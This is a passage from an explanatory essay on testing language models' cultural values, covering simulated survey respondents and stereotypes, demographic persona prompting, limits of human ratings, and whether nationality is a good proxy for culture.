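Besides varying too little, simulated people can reflect stereotypes. Yao and colleagues tested for this by asking participants both for their own views and for what they thought their community expected. In nearly all the cultures tested, including Korean culture, the simulated people's views were closer to those expectations than to the participants' own views.

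That is a serious fault in a simulated opinion poll, but it may be harmless or even helpful elsewhere. For example, a daughter who asks how her relatives will react if she puts her father in a care home wants to know what the community expects. The developer has to decide whether the model should represent people's own opinions or the community's expectations, and test it against the matching set of answers.

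### Simulated groups within a country

Companies and researchers also use models to imitate particular groups, such as older voters or university graduates. The evidence on how well this works depends on the kind of test. Song and colleagues told seven models to act as men or women, young or old people, people on the left or right, and people with or without a degree. They compared how each model's values shifted with the real differences between these groups in a large European survey. A score of 1 means that the model's values shifted in exactly the same direction as the real group's, and 0 means no relation.

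The models averaged 0.60 on the longer questionnaire. They did very well with age, scoring 0.95 for people aged 20 to 39 and 0.89 for those over 80, but badly with women (0.06) and university graduates (0.10). For replies to everyday requests, the average fell to −0.03. Telling the models to act as an 80-year-old still changed their replies, but not in the ways that 80-year-olds differ from other people.

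Yao and colleagues found that telling a model which culture or demographic group to represent brought its answers closer to those of real people, but answers from a random subset of real participants were closer still. The simulated people also resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A government that used them to test a pension policy could miss older people's objections.

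*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* proposes a possible remedy: building simulated people from the combinations of values that real survey respondents hold, so that the model does not have to guess a person's values from age and nationality. This should make the simulated people more varied, but it requires a recent survey of the country, and simulated respondents are most attractive where no such survey exists.

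### Asking people from the culture

The most convincing test would be to ask members of a society to judge the replies. For example, 200 Koreans could compare answers from an ordinary model and one tuned on Korean values, without knowing which was which. The large collections of human ratings give only indirect evidence.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the default replies of 21 models varied less than people's preferences did. The replies mostly expressed secular and self-expressive values in every language, though some models switched to more traditional replies in Hindi. This is good evidence that many users do not get the kind of reply they would choose, but it does not show whether a culturally tuned model would please them more.

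Ratings are also a poor measure of values, because people have many reasons for liking a reply. A Korean judge might prefer the tuned model's answer because it was shorter. Yao and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons raters gave in their written feedback in PRISM, the collection of conversations with raters from 75 countries. Although they chose only conversations about values or controversial subjects, just 11.4 percent of the feedback mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent factual accuracy. Raters did not mention values steadily more often as the values expressed in the two replies grew further apart.

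The team instead asked participants directly to rank the values that mattered in a situation and then write the reply they considered right. A language model judged that the reply fitted the ranking in 95 percent of cases, but in only 85 percent when the researchers swapped the top two values. The order therefore carried information that a thumbs-up would have lost. This method takes participants far longer than giving a rating, and people who write down their values first may feel obliged to follow them.

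### Is a nation a culture?

Nearly all these tests compare a model with a country. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that nationality is a poor way to define a culture. They reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 percent used nationality to separate cultures. Many of the researchers were uneasy about such shortcuts, and 28 percent of the papers acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group.

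Like the anthropologists who criticized the Pentagon's models, Zhou and colleagues argue that a fixed list of facts about a country cannot capture its culture, because people keep making and disputing it. They also distinguish between internet text that shows how people behave and text that describes their behavior. Many people in the American Midwest, for example, call a fizzy drink "pop." A conversation in which someone orders a pop is evidence of how Midwesterners talk, but a post that says "Midwesterners say pop" is evidence of what its writer believes about them, and that belief can persist after the habit changes. People still describe a true Pittsburgher as unpretentious and fond of sports, a picture that comes from the city's immigrant and industrial past, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities. Zhou and colleagues conclude that software that collects statements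 about cultures can learn only stereotypes.

This argument is persuasive for posts on culture shock or scenes from television comedies. It applies less to surveys, in which people answer for themselves, and to recordings of people talking about something else. "Only" is too strong even for the posts, since some stereotypes are true and a Midwesterner may have written the post about pop. But software that reads only the posts can't distinguish true stereotypes from false ones.

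Yao and colleagues offer the best reply from people who build such measures. They accept that a country contains many groups, but argue that cultural communities are still a useful level between one set of values for everyone and a separate set for each user. Their data support both points. A random sample from a community gave a better estimate of its values than a larger sample from one of the other three communities. On one measure, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Nationality is therefore informative, but a developer who knows only a user's nationality misses differences between demographic groups that are nearly as large.

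The four countries are all in Asia, and three share a Confucian heritage, so a wider selection might have shown larger differences between cultures. Yao and colleagues also let participants choose which situations best reflected their culture. Singaporeans chose religion and politics more often than the others did, while Chinese participants tended to choose family. These differences would not have appeared in a test that used the same questions for every country.

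Zhou and colleagues would prefer that developers set aside the general goal of cultural competence for now and adapt each product to its users. For example, a shopping assistant should not buy food that breaks a customer's religious rules, and developers can check whether it does. They suggest that for a health chatbot, how well patients understand medical language may matter more than what country they come from. The developer would then group test patients by how much they know about medicine and check whether each group understood when to take their pills.
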